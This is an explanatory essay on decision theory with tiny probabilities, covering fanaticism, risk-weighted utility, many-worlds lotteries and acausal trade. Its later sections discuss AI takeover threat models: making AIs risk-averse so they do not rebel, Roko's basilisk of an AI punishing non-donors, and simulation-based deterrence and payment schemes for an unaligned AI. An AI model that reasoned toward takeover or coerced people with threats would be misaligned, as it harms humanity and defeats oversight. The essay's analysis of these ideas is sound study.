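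The repaired rule still gives far too much weight to small differences in probability around the cut-off. Under it, saving one life with a probability just above the cut-off is better than saving 10^80 lives with a probability just below. Defenders can say that the cut-off is vague, like the boundary between a hill and a mountain. That is more believable than a precise cut-off, but tiny changes in probability would still matter enormously somewhere in the vague region.

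Many rescue bets would pass such a test anyway. Beckstead and Thomas use a cut-off of 1 in 100,000 as an illustration. Under that cut-off, a 1 in 1,000 bet counts in full, but a Powerball jackpot is far too unlikely to count.

### Bounded utility

A bounded utility function has a maximum that no outcome can exceed. Suppose the utility of saving x lives is

x/(x + 1,000).

Saving one life has a utility of about 0.001, and saving 1,000 lives has a utility of 0.5. The utility never reaches 1, however many lives someone saves. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is worth 0.005, about five times as much as saving one life for certain, so an agent with this utility function agrees with Carlsmith. But a 1 in 10,000 chance is never worth more than 0.0001, a tenth as much as saving one life for certain, even if it would save everyone who will ever live.

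Even if a utility curve flattens, some finite prize always justifies the gamble as long as the curve rises without limit. This is true of both the square root and the logarithm, which Kelly betting maximises.

The main difficulty is that an agent near the maximum becomes almost indifferent to enormous gains. Beckstead and Thomas describe two bets on a coin toss. One gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is close enough to the maximum, the agent should choose the first bet to avoid the extra second of misery, even though heads and tails are equally likely.

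The agent's position on the curve can also depend on distant events. If the utility function covers the whole world, and billions of lives are already going well in other galaxies, saving a million people here adds almost nothing to total utility. A defender can avoid this by applying the limit only to the good that the agent's own choice does. But ten thousand people using the function above would each choose to save one life for certain over a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000, even though the gambles together would save ten times as many lives on average.

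Supporters of bounded utility can accept these results to avoid worse ones. Bounded utility rules out a game that is better than every prize it offers, and it gives no reason to pursue infinite goods. Carlsmith's coin tosses also lead to fanaticism if utility has no limit. He calls this a red flag and gives it as a reason for his interest in bounded functions. But the forum essay *Why I'm a fanatic* treats the problems with infinities as a mathematical oddity that affects many views, and describes indifference to massive gains as harder to accept.

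*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that developers should train AI systems to have this kind of preference about money and computing power. In its main example, an AI's utility from w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), and the AI expects a rebellion to have a 50% chance of winning it vast resources. If the AI also believes there is a 51% chance that people will pay it what they promise, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. By the same formula, 20 cents would outweigh a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over. The plan would not restrain an AI that was almost certain to win, and it works only if developers can train the preference reliably.

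### Risk-weighted utility

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak adjusts the weight given to a prize's probability and leaves the prize's value unchanged. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome. For each better outcome, they add the extra utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well and r expresses their attitude to risk.

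For example, suppose a day at the beach has a utility of 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm weather and 6 in hot weather, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The chance of getting at least 3 is 0.8, and the chance of getting 6 is 0.4. If r(p) = p, the trip is worth

2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4,

which is its ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², it is worth

2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

Squaring makes a small probability much smaller, so the agent gives less weight to unlikely good outcomes. For the agent to prefer a bet with a single prize, the prize must be more than 1/r(p) times as good as the sure alternative.

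| Chance of winning | Prize needed under expected value | Prize needed with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the sure good | 4 times |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

In the earlier example of a $1,000,000 rescue, a fair $1,000 bet had ten times the expected value of direct spending. With r(p) = p², the bet's 0.001 chance of winning counts for a thousandth as much, so direct spending is a hundred times as good as the bet.

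Buchak's theory makes long shots harder to justify, but it doesn't rule out fanaticism. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, the weight r(p) is above zero for any possible prize, so if utility has no limit, a large enough prize can still make up for a small weight. Buchak claims that rational people can differ in how they weigh risk, while expected value theory allows only one attitude.

A difficulty for this theory is that its answer depends on what else the agent includes in the calculation. In the example of the distant planet, an agent with r(p) = p² who ignores the planet values the sure life at 1 and the 10% chance of 11 lives at 0.11. If the agent includes the planet's possible populations, the total is 4.12 with the sure life and 4.22 with the gamble, so the gamble is better.

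Including other people's bets has a similar effect. Suppose 1,000 donors can each save one life or take an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of saving many. A donor who considers only their own bet needs a prize of 1,000,000 lives to justify taking it. If the donors judge all their bets together by the same rule, about 2,100 lives per win is enough to justify betting, because at least one of them will probably win.

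Buchak recognises that donors must decide whether to see giving as individual or collective. A donor who sees it as individual should take what others are doing as given. That makes the difference easier to explain, but a cautious person's choice between saving one life for certain and taking a long shot can still depend on how broadly they define the decision.

### Preventing a disaster or buying a lottery ticket

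Risk aversion does not always count against a small chance of doing great good. Buchak compares three kinds of charity. One reduces the chance of a terrible event, such as nuclear war. Another gives a reliable benefit, such as better health. The third raises the chance of an extraordinary success, such as settling other planets.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster with a utility of −100, a 1% chance of a triumph with a utility of 100, and a 98% chance of an ordinary outcome with a utility of 0. A donation can remove the chance of disaster, add about 1 unit of utility to the ordinary outcome, or raise the chance of triumph to 2%. Each option adds 1 to expected utility. With r(p) = p², however, preventing the disaster adds 1.99 to risk-weighted expected utility, improving the ordinary outcome adds 1.00, and raising the chance of triumph adds only 0.03.

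A cautious donor may therefore prefer a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, which works like insurance, to a certain benefit. Buchak notes that risk aversion alone is never a reason to prefer the reliable charity to both the insurance and the lottery ticket, which offers a small chance of a huge payoff. A cautious donor prefers the insurance, and one who likes risk prefers the lottery ticket.

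How much a small improvement in the odds of a rescue counts depends heavily on how likely the disaster already is. With r(p) = p², reducing the chance of failure from 1% to 0.9% counts nearly 2,000 times as much as reducing it from 100% to 99.9%. A cautious agent would therefore give up very little for a slim chance of rescue in an almost hopeless case. If there is nothing to give up, the agent should still take the chance, because any improvement in the odds is worth having.

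### When caution favours extinction

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) uses Buchak's theory to challenge longtermism, the view that ensuring a long and good future for humanity is among the most urgent priorities. Many longtermists support work to reduce the risk of human extinction because the future could contain an enormous number of happy lives. But the future could also contain an enormous number of miserable lives, and a cautious person gives those more weight.

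Pettigrew considers four possible futures and counts one year of extremely happy life as one unit of value. The table shows how much each future contributes to the total under expected value and under the risk function r(p) = p^1.5. Someone with this risk function values an even chance of seeing 100 new bird species about as highly as seeing 35 for certain.

| Future | Value | Probability | Contribution to expected value | Contribution with r(p) = p^1.5 |
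|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 10^14 | 3.2 × 10^11 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | About 99% | 10^11 | 10^11 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | −10^12 | −1.5 × 10^12 |

Under expected value, the happy future outweighs the miserable one by a hundred to one, but with the risk weighting, the miserable future outweighs all the others combined. Reducing the risk of extinction makes every kind of survival more likely, including the miserable kind, so this cautious person should prefer a charity that makes a painless extinction more likely.

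Pettigrew argues that less cautious people may have to accept this too, because they are choosing on behalf of others. If the leader of a roped group of eight climbers knows that three of them would refuse a dangerous section, she should probably turn back, even though the other five would go on. By the same reasoning, anyone making a decision that could seriously harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them.

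He does not recommend extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that the longtermists' account of value is flawed, or that their view that only outcomes matter is, but he stays neutral.

The result also depends on guesses that nobody can check. If the chance of the miserable future were 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10 million, the same cautious person would want to reduce the risk of extinction. Pettigrew finds that the result can also reverse if art, science and other achievements make the happy future a few times better, or if donations can improve the quality of a surviving civilisation as well as its chance of survival. So longtermists cannot take the choice of decision theory for granted, but the argument gives little reason to think that a cautious person should oppose preventing extinction.

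### Known odds and guessed odds

A lottery operator can state the exact chance of winning, but nobody can state the exact chance that a research project will prevent a war. A theory that gives sensible advice when the odds are known can give very bad advice when someone has made up the probability.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the danger in 2009 with a story known as Pascal's mugging. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something far more valuable. Pascal doesn't believe him but admits there is a tiny chance he is telling the truth. The mugger then increases the promised reward until the expected value of handing over the wallet is positive.

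Suppose the wallet holds $100, and Pascal thinks there is a 1 in a billion chance that the mugger will keep his promise, whatever its size. Pascal then expects to gain by handing over the wallet if the mugger promises more than $100 billion. But the mugger can easily promise more, and a larger promise should be harder to believe. If Pascal puts the chance of receiving a reward of $N at 1/N, the expected reward is only $1 whatever the mugger promises, and Pascal should keep his wallet.

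This is a good reason to refuse in practice, though it doesn't refute fanaticism. Nobody has shown that the probability must always fall as quickly as the promise grows, and a fanatic has to take seriously even a small chance that it doesn't. A probability cut-off or bounded utility gives more reliable protection. Carlsmith separates muggings from draws with known odds because in a mugging, the mugger is trying to exploit the victim and the probability is largely invented.

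Even an honest estimate can be too high. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay realised that they had preferred the sure life partly because, in a real emergency, they would doubt that the gamble's chance was really 1%. That is a sensible doubt, and expected value theory can allow for it. Suppose an agent estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, but half of such estimates are ten times too high and the rest are correct. The agent should use a probability of

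0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00055.

Some people also dislike not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Buchak describes a rule for an agent who can give only a range of probabilities. The agent calculates the expected utility at both ends of the range and takes a weighted average, with more weight on the lower figure if they dislike ambiguity. Someone who dislikes ambiguity may prefer the reliable charity both to trying to prevent a disaster and to buying a chance of triumph. Risk aversion alone cannot justify both preferences.

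A rescue bet often combines a known chance with one known only within a range. Suppose the agent knows that a ticket has a 0.001 chance of paying for a rescue, but knows only that a funded rescue has between a 10% and a 90% chance of working. The overall chance of success is then between 0.0001 and 0.0009. An agent who gives both ends equal weight should treat it as 0.0005. An agent who gives the lower end three-quarters of the weight should treat it as 0.0003, so the rescue must be two-thirds more valuable to justify the same ticket.

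## Does it help if every outcome happens in some branch?

Someone who distrusts very small chances might feel differently about a bet that was certain to win somewhere. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics seems to make such bets possible. In 2010 a writer known as Roko used it to argue that altruists could gamble to fund efforts to prevent a global catastrophe.

### Branches and their weights

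Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at the smallest scale, often predicts only probabilities. For example, a photon (a particle of light) that meets a half-silvered mirror has an even chance of passing through or bouncing off. The equations describe both results. In the textbook account, a measurement makes one of them real at random and the other disappears.

In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed that both results occur. In his account, the universe divides into a branch in which the photon passed through and a branch in which it bounced off, and each branch contains an observer who sees only one result. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* explains that supporters like this view because it takes the equations literally and adds nothing to them. Physicists still disagree about whether it is true, and ordinary experiments cannot settle the question because it predicts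 the same results as the textbook account.

The equations give each branch a number called an amplitude. Squaring the size of the amplitude gives the branch's weight, so amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 give weights of 0.36 and 0.64. The weights add up to 1 and equal the probabilities in the textbook account. If an experimenter repeats a measurement with these two weights 100 times, the branches in which the result with weight 0.36 comes up between 26 and 46 times carry about 97% of the total weight. Observers in those branches see roughly the frequencies they would expect from ordinary probability.

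A bet's value depends on the total weight of its winning branches, not on how many there are. A gambler who wins a quantum bet and then sends another photon at a mirror splits one winning branch into two, each with half the weight. If the number of branches mattered, gamblers could improve a bet by splitting branches this way after they won.

### The Quantum Billionaire Trick

Roko was a prolific contributor to LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. On 22 July 2010 he wrote about people who thought preventing an AI catastrophe was the most important thing in the world. They wanted to give the cause everything they could without neglecting their families, and some donors' partners had threatened to leave them over the money. He offered an answer the next day in "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick".

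LessWrong soon deleted the post. RationalWiki, a website critical of the forum, keeps an archived copy, which the academic article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* lists among its references. Most people know the scheme through RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a secondary account that openly mocks it. In that account, the donor buys a lottery ticket after firmly committing to give any winnings to AI research. The donor then wins in some branch, where the research receives a fortune, and loses only the price of a ticket in every other branch. The plan also involved deals with AIs in other branches, which raises the separate question of whether a winning branch can pay for a rescue in a losing one. Roko answered "sure" when a commenter asked whether he was really doing all this.

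The commitment makes sense, because a winner who kept half the money would halve the average gift. But the trick eases donors' burden mainly by making them give less. Suppose someone who gives $20,000 a year switches to buying a $2 ticket every week. At fair odds, their winnings average $104 a year across all branches, weighted by branch weight. Their average gift falls by more than 99%, so the switch does more good only if a dollar in a billionaire's gift achieves about 190 times as much as a dollar in an ordinary one. Shulman thinks that very large donors tend to do less good per dollar, and a real lottery would make the comparison worse because the house keeps part of the ticket money.

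The post became famous for a different argument, now called "Roko's basilisk" after a mythical creature that kills with a look. Roko speculated that a well-meaning future AI might punish people who had known about the danger and not given all they could, because the fear of punishment would make them give more. His lottery ticket was supposed to satisfy such an AI cheaply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, called him an idiot, deleted the discussion and banned the topic, which made the argument far better known. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, other users had promptly rejected the argument, and Roko had meant it as a reason not to build such an AI. The argument's main flaw is that once the AI exists, punishing people for old decisions uses up resources and cannot change what they did. An AI also has no reason to threaten people who ignore threats. LessWrong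 lifted the ban in October 2015, and Yudkowsky has called deleting the post a huge mistake.

### Many losers and a few winners

A later LessWrong discussion, *Lotteries & MWI* (many-worlds interpretation), considers the bet without the threat. The opening post describes lotteries as a way to "funnel some money from many of you to a few of you". Here "you" means what philosophers call the ticket buyer's successors, the different people the buyer becomes in different branches.

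Suppose the agent with $1,000 stakes it on a fair quantum bet that pays $1,000,000. Successors in branches with a total weight of 0.999 are each $1,000 poorer, and those in the remaining 0.001 are each $999,000 richer. The weighted gains and losses cancel out. If the operator keeps 40%, as one commenter's state lottery does, the same prize goes to successors in branches with a total weight of only 0.0006. Commenters in the thread call this loss "friction" and suggest roulette, risky shares or bitcoin games that charge under 2%.

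The prize comes from other players, or from the operator, in the winner's own branch, so the bet doesn't move money from one branch to another. If those players would have spent the money on the same rescue, that branch gains nothing from the bet.

One commenter asked why anyone would want to make a few successors richer at the expense of the rest. The answer was that some purchases have a minimum price. If a tornado kills 999,999 successors in a million, the only survivor may be the one who won enough to build a storm cellar. The commenter then asked how anyone could unknowingly be so doomed that a lottery was their best hope. The reply was that someone too poor to survive a disaster loses very little by buying a ticket. They would die anyway if the disaster came, and a win might give them enough money to live through it.

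This is a threshold payoff, and it can justify the ticket only if the buyer has no better use for the money. Suppose a tornado strikes the buyer's home in branches with 1% of the weight, and the ticket wins in branches with one-millionth of the weight, regardless of the weather. The cellar then saves the buyer in branches with a total weight of 1 in 100 million. Another commenter pointed out that moving house would work better and cost less. The thread's more realistic example is someone with a miserable medical condition that about $1 million would cure.

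### When a draw divides the world

A buyer's successors get different results only if something makes the draw come out differently in different branches. One commenter objected that lottery odds describe people's ignorance of how the balls will tumble, whereas branch weights come from quantum mechanics. Bruce (2004) argues in *Schrödinger's Rabbits* that tumbling balls magnify tiny differences so fast that moving one electron on the other side of the world would soon change the balls' positions. A draw held next week therefore probably has different winners in different branches. But if the winning number is already in a sealed envelope, it is the same for all the buyer's successors.

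The buyer can get round this by using a quantum random number generator to choose the ticket. Suppose there are 1,000 tickets, the winning number is in the envelope, and the prize would pay for the rescue. The buyer could choose a favourite number or use the generator.

| How the buyer chooses the ticket | Chance that at least one branch wins | Average weight of the winning branches |
|---|---|---|
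| Favourite number | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Quantum generator | 1 | 0.001 |

With a favourite number, practically all the successors win together or lose together. With the generator, the buyer holds each ticket in a thousandth of the weight, so a thousandth of the weight is certain to win. (This assumes that the buyer's own choice is not already subject to quantum chance, and that the win must come from this ticket.)

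The same method works for bets that a computer decides. The bitcoin game SatoshiDice used calculations that were not random, though nobody could predict their results. One commenter therefore considered letting a quantum generator choose when to stake 25 bitcoins at about 10 to 1, to end up with around 248 in one universe out of ten. The commenter could not decide whether this was a great idea or a terrible one.

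### Why the ranking of bets stays the same

The answer depends on which column of the table matters. Someone who believes in a single world can rank bets by expected utility, where p is an outcome's probability and u is its utility:

p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

Someone who believes in branches, and cares about each in proportion to its weight, calculates

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

The weights equal the probabilities, so the two sums are the same and both people rank every bet in the same order. The fair $1,000 bet is worth 0.001 of a rescue to each of them. If they wanted the money for ordinary comforts and had square-root utility, both would refuse the bet.

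The difficult question is why anyone should care about branches in proportion to their weight. The physicist David Deutsch argued for doing so in 1999, and the philosopher David Wallace developed the argument in detail. The philosopher Hilary Greaves describes a branch's weight as a measure of how much an agent should care about that future.

A simplified version of the argument starts with a bet that pays $100 on one of two results with equal weight. If the bet paid on the other result instead, the agent would still get $100 in branches with half the total weight and nothing in the rest. An agent who cares only about what they get should be indifferent between these bets, and so should treat branches of equal weight as equally important.

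Now suppose winning has a weight of 2/3 and losing has a weight of 1/3. After a win, a second measurement, whose result doesn't matter to the agent, splits the winning branch into two branches with a weight of 1/3 each. There are now three branches of equal weight, and the agent wins in two of them. Winning should therefore count twice as much as losing, which matches the original weights. Similar steps work for other fractions.

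This reasoning assumes that an agent can judge each branch without considering what happens in the others. The philosopher Tim Maudlin challenges that assumption with the example of a student who wants to study both physics and history full time, and tosses a quantum coin so that one successor studies each subject. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* answers that neither successor gets what the student wanted, since each misses one of the subjects. The physicist Sean Carroll similarly notes that a successor who loses a dollar has little reason to be happy that another successor won a million. That is true after the bet, but beforehand, an even chance of a million dollars for one dollar is an excellent bet by either calculation.

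People who do not maximise expected utility may have to reconsider their choices if they come to believe that every outcome happens in some branch. An agent with Buchak's risk-weighted utility gives little weight to a 0.001 chance of a rescue. If the rescue is certain to happen in branches with a thousandth of the total weight, the agent could say that the overall result is no longer risky and judge it by the weighted sum, as Deutsch and Wallace recommend. The agent could also discount small branch weights just as they discount small probabilities, and so make the same choices as before. The many-worlds interpretation does not by itself determine which they should do.

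In *Lotteries & MWI*, one commenter drew a much stronger conclusion, that choices cannot affect the total across branches, because whenever a person buys a ticket, another version of them doesn't. The original poster replied that if someone playing noughts and crosses lets a quantum generator choose their first move and then plays to win, they will keep playing to win in most of the branches that follow, even if they change their mind in a few. The poster's view is better because a decision comes from a person's reasons and character, which are much the same in most of the branches just ahead. A good decision therefore usually gives most of the weight to branches where things go well.

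### Wanting at least one branch to succeed

Branching can change the decision for someone who cares about the chance that at least one branch succeeds, shown in the middle column of the table. A person might care about humanity's survival in this way, much as someone whose whole family was in danger might care especially that at least one of them lived. Such a person would gladly pay for a quantum bet that raised the chance of at least one branch succeeding from 0.001 to 1, even though it left the average weight of the successful branches unchanged.

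However, the rescue almost certainly gets funded in some branch even without a deliberate bet. As commenters on *Lotteries & MWI* pointed out, there are probably branches where a person who never gambles got drunk and bought the winning ticket, and others where an eccentric millionaire gave them a fortune. These branches have very little weight, but someone who only wants success in at least one branch, whatever its weight, already has it, so the bet adds nothing they care about.

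To avoid this, they could ask for success in a minimum share of the weight, such as a thousandth. Unlikely strokes of luck would probably fall short of that, and the $1,000 quantum bet would just reach it. But this preference leads to some terrible choices. Suppose a treatment will save the patient in every branch if a medical theory is true and in none if it is false, and the theory has a 50% chance of being true. The alternative is a quantum bet sure to save the patient in a thousandth of the weight. A rescuer who wants only to be sure of that thousandth should choose the bet, although the treatment saves the patient in 500 times as much weight on average.

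If it is especially good that humanity survives in at least one branch, it may also be especially bad that humanity dies out in at least one. A quantum bet that guarantees some successes usually guarantees some failures too, so a person who counted both would have no clear reason to prefer it.

### Splitting the timeline

Some people who want humanity to survive in at least one branch have proposed making important decisions with quantum random numbers. This can help only if the random choice affects the danger. If a quantum generator chooses the colour of a house, the colour will differ between branches, but an asteroid already on course for Earth would hit in all of them.

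Suppose a funder must back one of two plans for preventing a catastrophe. Exactly one of them would work, and the funder has no idea which. Backing either plan outright gives a 50% chance that every branch survives and a 50% chance that none does. If the funder uses a quantum coin to choose, it is certain that half the branches, measured by weight, will survive and the rest won't. The average surviving weight is 50% in both cases.

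The choice can help even if the branches' fates remain partly linked. If two equally weighted branches each face an independent 50% risk, the chance that at least one survives is 75%, compared with 50% if they share the same fate. With ten such branches, it is about 99.9%. But splitting cannot protect against a danger that all the branches share, just as backing more projects doesn't help a donor if all the projects rely on the same false theory.

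Randomising has a cost when the funder knows something about which plan is better. If the first plan has a 60% chance of being the one that works, backing it outright gives an average surviving weight of 60%, and tossing a quantum coin reduces this to 50%. A lopsided draw is much cheaper. If the generator chooses the first plan in 99% of the weight and the second in 1%, the average surviving weight is

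0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.598.

The funder gives up only 0.2 percentage points and guarantees that at least 1% of the weight survives. This is the most reasonable form of the proposal for someone who cares about having some survivors.

Even a guarantee that each plan is chosen in some branch may add little, because there may already be plenty of branches in which different people run the funder or the same people choose the other plan. Random movements of molecules influence the weather, people's brains and which genes a child inherits, and these effects build up over the years. Deliberate splitting helps most when a decision is close and people in nearly every branch would otherwise make the same choice. Nobody knows how quickly branches start to differ on such decisions, so it is hard to say how often those conditions hold.

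### Counting only the survivors

The quantum suicide thought experiment looks similar but relies on a different and much worse way of valuing branches. In a version Bruce describes, someone buys a lottery ticket and arranges to die instantly if it loses. All the surviving successors are rich, so a believer in many worlds supposedly has nothing to fear from the plan.

If the ticket wins in 0.001 of the weight, the person is alive and rich in that share and dead in the other 0.999. The story leaves out the branches in which the person dies and presents the remaining 0.001 as the whole outcome. Someone who values branches by weight includes the deaths, so the plan is as bad as it would be in a single world. The storm-cellar argument also includes the deaths. It compares survival in a small share of the weight with survival in none, and killing the losers never counts as an improvement.

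The branches in which the person dies are as real as the others. *Quantum suicide what worlds count* (2012), a blog post, imagines two strangers who pool their money and let a quantum event decide which of them dies. Neither expects to experience losing, but the post calls this reasoning faulty even if the many-worlds interpretation is true. The philosopher David Papineau notes that people can reasonably care about things they will never experience, such as what happens to their garden after they die. What happens to their family matters far more. Wallace adds that even if there were only one world, nobody would experience being dead, so the same reasoning would imply that people in it should not expect to die.

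The plan would also be disastrous in practice. Bruce calculates that if the ticket had a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and the machine had a 1% chance of injuring its user instead of killing them, the user would be a million times as likely to survive poor and badly hurt as rich and unharmed.

A few physicists and philosophers think that people should expect to find themselves among the survivors. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* names the physicist Max Tegmark as one of them, and argues that no decisive argument refutes someone who leaves out the branches in which they die when considering only their own future experiences. But it accepts that such a person may have other reasons to care about those branches, such as the grief of the people they leave behind.

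Even if every outcome happens in some branch, quantum suicide cannot improve a bet to fund a rescue. In the losing branches, the people still need rescuing, and they have also lost the bettor, who might have found another way to help them.

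## Could a winning branch pay for a rescue in the losing ones?

After branches split, they cannot send each other money or messages. A rescue in a losing branch therefore needs someone there who can carry it out, and who does so because they expect winners in other branches to repay them. Roko's 2010 plan included such deals with AIs in other branches.

Acausal trade is an exchange between parties who cannot communicate or affect each other, in which each does what the other wants because it expects the other to do the same. Neither can check or enforce the bargain, so each has to work out how the other reasons and predict from that what it will do.

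### Why a lottery win is not enough

Suppose the agent stakes its $1,000 on a fair quantum bet that pays $1,000,000 in branches with 0.001 of the weight. A surgeon who could carry out the rescue in the losing branches cares about money in every branch in proportion to its weight. If the agent gives the surgeon all the money in the winning branches, the surgeon's average gain is 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000. The surgeon would then accept a loss of up to about $1,001 in the losing branches, because 0.999 × $1,001 is about $1,000.

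The agent therefore can't get an operation that costs the surgeon $1,000,000. It could get one that costs $900, but it could have paid for that with the original $1,000 and skipped the bet.

Trade across branches is more promising when someone in the losing branches can provide the rescue by giving up very little and the winners have vast resources. Writing on the subject has focused on an AI that takes over the world. Such an AI could let humanity live by giving up one planet out of a whole universe. The winners would be people in other branches whose AI turned out well, and who now have a universe of resources to trade with.

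### An AI that might be a copy

Rolf Nelson proposed an early version in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He imagined an AI that wants only to finish a long calculation and is about to turn the Earth into a computer to do it, killing everyone. Nelson suggested making a public promise in advance. If people get a friendly AI instead, they will have it create a copy of the hostile one with the same beliefs and observations. They will switch the copy off if it tries to destroy humanity, and let it finish the calculation if it doesn't. The hostile AI has read this promise on the internet and cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy.

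Suppose the AI has a 95% chance of finishing the calculation if it spares the Earth. Destroying the Earth guarantees success if the AI is the original and failure if it is the copy. Destroying the Earth is then better only if the AI is more than 95% sure that it is the original, so even a 6% chance of being the copy should deter it.

The philosopher Adam Elga had described a human version in 2004. Dr Evil is planning to destroy the Earth when he learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr Evil should surrender, because he may be the duplicate. Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion, and in the blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson guessed that Elga himself would not surrender.

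Nelson's blog also lists six ways the plan could fail. For example, the AI might destroy the world before considering whether it was in a simulation, or its makers might have programmed it to believe it wasn't. He thought the plan was unlikely to succeed but still worth trying.

Nick Bostrom briefly discussed a similar idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), under the name "anthropic capture". *Message to Any Future AI* extends what it calls "Rolf Nelson's attack" to simulations inside other simulations, so that an AI could never be sure it had reached the real world.

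### Ten planets for one

David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) relies on payment rather than the threat Nelson used. The plan begins in a branch where humanity builds an AI that is far more capable than people and shares their aims. Together they spread through the universe and spend a small part of their wealth simulating many worlds in which a society like ours is about to build advanced AI. The simulations have to fool only a young AI that has just become clever enough to take over. If computer simulations were not convincing enough, the winners could use real planets surrounded by fake stars.

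When an AI takes over one of these worlds, the winners watch what it does. To earn the payment, it must leave people alive and free and stop anyone from building another dangerous AI. It must also change its code so that it will never harm people and will leave them the Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to tell whether its world is real. If it does, the winners reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that harms people, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation, gets at most a computer to run on.

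Now consider an AI that has taken over a real world. Suppose it wants to turn as many planets as possible into paperclips, and thinks there is a probability q that it is in a simulation. If its world is real, sparing the Earth costs it one planet, and it can still take the rest of the universe. If its world is a simulation, sparing the Earth earns it ten planets. Sparing the Earth is therefore better when

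10q > 1 − q,

which means that q must be more than 1/11, or about 9%.

| Probability of being in a simulation | Expected planets gained by sparing the Earth | Expected planets lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.99 | −0.89 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.95 | −0.45 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 0.50 | +4.50 |
| 90% | 9.00 | 0.10 | +8.90 |

In Matolcsi's example of how the AI might estimate q, humanity succeeds in half the branches, and the winners in each simulate two takeovers. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that finds it has taken over a world should think there is a 2/3 chance that it is in a simulation. By the same formula, sparing the Earth gains the AI 6.3 planets on average.

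### What the winners have to pay

The winners could raise q by running more simulations, but each one adds to the bill. Let W be the weight of the branches where humanity wins and L the weight of those where it loses. If the winners run n simulations and pay g planets in each, the odds that an AI is in a simulation are nW to L. Sparing the Earth is then better for the AI when nWg is greater than L, or

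ng > L/W.

The left side is the total number of planets that the winners hand over in each winning branch. A million simulations that hand over ten planets each are therefore worth the same to this AI as one that hands over ten million. Soares, Matolcsi's main critic, objected that the number of simulations makes no difference, and Matolcsi agreed for an AI that reasons in this way. He would still run many, in case a less careful AI was more impressed by the thought that it was probably in a simulation.

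The AI may have to give up more than one planet to carry out the rescue. The fastest way to start colonising space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, so leaving people alive could delay the AI. The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that about three galaxies become permanently unreachable each year, or 1 in 5 billion of the reachable universe. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI no more than 1 in 100 million of the reachable universe, even if aliens are also expanding towards us.

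The table shows the payment at which the AI breaks even for each of these costs. Ord's figures imply about 15 billion reachable galaxies. With 100 billion stars per galaxy and one planet per star, a universe is worth about 1.5 × 10^21 planets.

| Share of the weight where humanity wins | Payment if sparing the Earth costs one planet | Payment if it costs a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 planet | 1 in 100 million of a universe |
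| 1% | 99 planets | 1 in a million of a universe |
| 1 in a million | 1 million planets | 1% of a universe |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion planets | 10 universes |
| 2^−75 | 25 universes | 4 × 10^14 universes |

The winners in each branch have only one universe's resources to use. If sparing the Earth requires one planet, they have enough even when they hold only a billionth of the weight. If it requires a year's delay, they need far more weight.

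### Seventy-five coincidences

The last row comes from Nate Soares, a colleague of Eliezer Yudkowsky who writes as So8res. His essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022) had already rejected the hope that an AI would leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. In comments under the essay, which Matolcsi quotes, Soares considered payment from branches where humanity succeeds. If success required 75 coincidences, each with even odds, then each one halves the weight of the winning branches, leaving them 2^−75 of the total, or about 3 in 10^23. Even if the winners gave away all 1.5 × 10^21 of their stars, the payment would be worth only about 0.04 of a star to an AI that values branches in proportion to their weight.

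Soares also pointed out that a 20% chance of success does not mean that 20% of branches succeed. There might be a 20% chance that the problem is easy enough for nearly every branch to solve, and an 80% chance that it is too hard for almost all of them. In that case, there would be many winning branches only if very few others needed rescuing.

Matolcsi replied that the world is too chaotic for the outcome to be so nearly fixed several years ahead. A war over Taiwan, for instance, could halt computer chip production. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, estimated the effect of chance using Soares's own career. Suppose Soares's work lowers the risk of a takeover by just 1 in 10 billion. Small random events determine whether he falls ill, and an extra week of health adds about a thousandth to a 20-year career. That week would lower the risk by about 1 in 10 trillion, which is billions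 of times larger than 2^−75.

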